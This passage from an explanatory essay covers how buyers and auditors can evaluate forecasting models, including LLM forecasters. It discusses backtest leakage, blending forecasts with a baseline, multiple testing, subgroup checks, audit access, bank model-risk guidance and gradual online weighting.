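Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this formula by planting leaks. Stadie had also worked on the AIA Forecaster. They trained two copies of a language model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Training on one document that included the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of these gains well but gave too high a figure for the hardest questions. An average leakage rate can therefore mislead, because a few leaks on hard questions matter more than many on easy ones.

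Leakage through a model's training data is harder to find. A common check is to compare the model's accuracy on events before and after its training data ended, and to take better results on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended. The training data could not have contained those outcomes, yet four of the models did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. Training data is a better guide to the world just after it ends than a year later, so accuracy declines even without leakage.

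A sudden jump in error at the cutoff date is better evidence of leakage, because a model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. An auditor can also compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. If the first model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 after the cutoff and the comparison model's worsens by 0.03 over the same dates, the estimated leakage is 0.02. This estimate is valid only if both models lose accuracy at a similar rate as their knowledge ages. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, they found an apparent leak of 0.055 that a better-matched model did not support.

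Among current models, only GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump, of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with only 60 questions from before that date. Three other leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs. But the tests could reliably detect only effects of 0.05 to 0.11, at least ten times the gain in the sample-size example. Finding no significant jump in a backtest therefore cannot establish that a small advantage is real. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* advises researchers to list the remaining routes for leakage, and a buyer can ask a vendor for the same list.

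### Adding information while losing

A model can be less accurate than the baseline and still improve it. Let A be the baseline's Brier score, B the model's, and D the mean squared gap between their forecasts. If the model gets weight w and the baseline gets the rest, the mixture scores

(1 − w)A + wB − w(1 − w)D

The best weight on the model is

w* = ½ − (B − A)/(2D)

This is positive whenever the model trails the baseline by less than D. The buyer can calculate all three quantities from the record without knowing how the model works.

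On the heavily traded markets in Alur and colleagues' study, the price scored 0.111 and their system 0.126. A mixture that gave the system one-third of the weight scored 0.106. These scores imply that D was about 0.044, so the two forecasts typically differed by 21 percentage points. With D that large and the system trailing by only 0.015, the formula gives the system a weight of about a third. This is in line with their regression, whose 95% interval for the weight, 0.12 to 0.47, excludes zero. Someone who did not trust an estimated weight could have simply averaged the two forecasts. By the same formula, the average would have scored about 0.107, still better than the price alone.

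Alur and colleagues left out one question at a time, estimated the weight from the rest, and scored the mixture on the omitted question. Each market appeared five times, so the other four questions about it could remain in the data used to estimate the weight. Leaving out the whole market would be a stricter test. An auditor should also try mixing the price with a constant forecast, such as the base rate. If that helps just as much, the model may be correcting overconfident prices without adding information.

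Estimating a weight can also make forecasts worse. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the system's score worsened from 0.075 to 0.079 when Alur and colleagues combined its forecasts with the market price, which had an estimated weight of 0.14.

Feng and colleagues found a similar benefit from blending equal and optimised weights when forecasting US share returns one month ahead. The blend, with proportions based on the forecasts' past accuracy and differences, beat the historical mean, although neither set of weights did so alone. The gains shrank when the researchers extended the data to December 2024.

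### Parts, versions and subgroups

A buyer can test some of a model's parts without the vendor's help by building public substitutes. She might start with the plain average, give recent forecasts more weight, extremise the result and compare its accuracy with that of the vendor's forecast. If the vendor's forecast is no more accurate than the last public version, she has no reason to pay for the model's secret parts.

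A cooperative vendor can supply more, such as the individual forecasts and the combined forecast before each adjustment. The auditor should remove parts in different orders, because two parts may do the same job. Removing either one alone would then make little difference, and an auditor who stopped there might wrongly conclude that neither is useful. In the AIA Forecaster, for example, the supervisor agent seemed to help by itself but added no visible improvement once the fixed correction was in place.

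The more versions a vendor tests, the more likely it is that one will look good by luck. Suppose a vendor tests fifty versions on 500 questions, none is truly better than the baseline, and their results are independent. With s = 0.1, the best version will appear to improve the Brier score by about 0.010. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by fifty, which raises the sample needed to detect a gain of 0.005 from 3,100 questions to about 6,800. Choosing one version on old questions and testing only that version on new ones usually takes fewer new questions. A buyer who tries ten vendors needs to correct for the number of vendors in the same way.

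An audit should check results by subgroup, because a good average can hide large losses. A model with an overall gain of 0.005 might gain 0.020 on four-fifths of the questions and lose 0.055 on the rest. A buyer who knew this could use the model only for the questions it handles well. For risk scores, the auditor should also compare false positive and false negative rates between groups of people, since these can differ greatly even when overall accuracy is equal.

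Testing enough subgroups will produce false alarms too. If none of ten independent subgroups has a real difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 40%. The plan should therefore name a few important subgroups in advance. Each needs a large sample of its own, so the auditor may learn little from a small subgroup.

To detect drift, the buyer should track the difference between the model's Brier score and the baseline's, since the model's own score can worsen when the questions become harder. The buyer also needs new evidence for each new version of the model.

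### What more access adds

| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Dated forecasts | Measure accuracy, calibration, drift and added information |
| Permission to submit cases | Change one input at a time, repeat runs and look for contradictions |
| Documents and data | Check the variables, training dates, test data and number of versions tried |
| Code and parameters | Reproduce the results, remove parts and search directly for failures |

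Auditors who can submit cases to a model can check whether its forecasts are consistent before any outcome is known. For example, an event cannot be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year, and two events together cannot be more likely than either alone. If a model's forecasts break these rules, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Passing these tests is little evidence of accuracy, because forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate.

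Testing a model from outside can cover only a small share of the possible cases. A score with 26 yes-or-no inputs has about 67 million combinations. If an auditor tries 3,000 cases at random and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. The test may miss rare combinations and crises unlike any in the record. Outside testing also cannot show that a model is right for a good reason, whereas a list of its variables can reveal a bad reason, such as Epic's use of antibiotics to predict sepsis.

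In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors of AI systems who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss problems they could search for directly if they had the model's parameters. They also want auditors to see the developer's documentation, data and internal test results, and they think technical, physical and legal safeguards can protect trade secrets. For forecasting, the documentation may be more useful than the parameters, because a list of abandoned versions can explain a suspiciously good test result.

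Banks already use models from vendors who withhold their code. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced rules from 2011, applies the same principles to vendors' models as to a bank's own. Good practice includes understanding a model's design and development data, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring it over time. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", a critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed.

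The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of US national banks, offers advice, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, so a plain average would normally fall outside it. The notice also withdrew older guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance defines model risk as financial harm to the bank, so it offers little to a loan applicant who thinks her score is wrong.

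The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a system like the AIA Forecaster. A separate OCC framework for bank examiners (2026) addresses such systems. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can move money may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that drafts internal documents.

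### When to adopt the complex model

A buyer should adopt the complex model when the lower bound of its gain outweighs all its drawbacks, including the licence and audit costs, any new errors, and the loss of people's ability to check and contest a result.

To put a price on a Brier gain, suppose each question concerns a loss of S dollars that the buyer can prevent by paying for a precaution. The precaution is equally likely to cost any amount between zero and S, and she pays whenever the forecast makes it worthwhile. Improving the Brier score by d then saves her an average of

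S × d / 2

per question. With S = $1 million and 200 questions a year, a gain of 0.005 is worth $500,000 a year. Other decisions would give other values, especially if most of them depend on a narrow range of probabilities.

Suppose the model costs $300,000 a year, including the audit, and that two different tests both measure a gain of 0.008:

| | 3,100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the gain | 0.0045 to 0.0115 | −0.0008 to 0.0168 |
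| Annual value at the lower bound | about $450,000 | about −$80,000 |
| Decision | Adopt | Keep the average and collect more data |

This rule is cautious. The best estimate of the annual value is $800,000 in both tests, and a buyer who cared only about expected profit might adopt the model after the smaller test. But vendors tend to present their most successful results, which is a reason to discount that estimate. Caution also makes more sense when switching back would be expensive.

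A court or parole board cannot measure every harm in dollars, but it can count some harms as errors. In the earlier prison example, an opaque model wrongly rated 250 people as high risk and the best transparent model wrongly rated 280. Suppose the lower bound of that 30-person advantage is 10. If the transparent score would let 12 people discover a data error and correct a wrong rating, those corrections would cancel the opaque model's assured advantage. Even without them, officials would have to decide whether 10 fewer mistakes justify denying everyone else a way to check their score. They should set the required margin before they see the results and compare the opaque model with the best transparent model available.

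### Keeping the average running

After adopting a complex model, the buyer should keep calculating the simple average. This takes almost no effort, and she can return to the average if the model fails. Each outcome also adds to the record of how the two compare, and a large gap between their forecasts is a useful warning.

She doesn't have to switch all at once, either. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* presents a method for shifting weight gradually. It starts from a forecasting model that the user cannot change and adds two correctors. One learns a stable pattern of errors from old data, and the other follows recent errors. As outcomes arrive, the method updates the weight on each of the three forecasts and rescales the weights to add up to one:

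new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−η × loss)

Here η controls how quickly the weights change. The method gradually reduces the weight on forecasts with larger losses, including a correction that has stopped working.

A buyer could apply the same rule to the simple average and a vendor's model. Suppose she gives the average a starting weight of 0.9, uses squared error as the loss and sets η to 0.5. A standard result guarantees that her total squared error will never exceed the average's by more than 0.21, which is 2 × ln(1/0.9), however bad the vendor's model is. Over 1,000 questions, that adds at most about 0.0002 to her Brier score. The drawback is that a good model gains weight slowly. If the vendor's Brier score is 0.01 better than the average's, its model will have only about 45% of the weight after 400 outcomes.

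The guarantee assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast and weakens when outcomes are delayed, so the paper relies on tests. Across 28 pairings of datasets and forecasting models, the method increased the error by at most 0.15% and reduced it by up to 11.5%. It also improved official forecasts of electricity demand in all seven European zones in the study. A single corrector raised the error by as much as 102% where the official forecast was already very accurate.

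The tests also identified three conditions for using the method. The forecasts being combined must change slowly compared with the delay before outcomes arrive. There must be enough outcomes to learn from, and they must be the same ones used for scoring. When the correctors learned from provisional electricity figures, forecasts scored against the final figures improved in only four of the seven zones. The method suits frequent forecasts with prompt and reliable outcomes, such as daily electricity demand, but not presidential elections, where the weights could be updated only once every four years.
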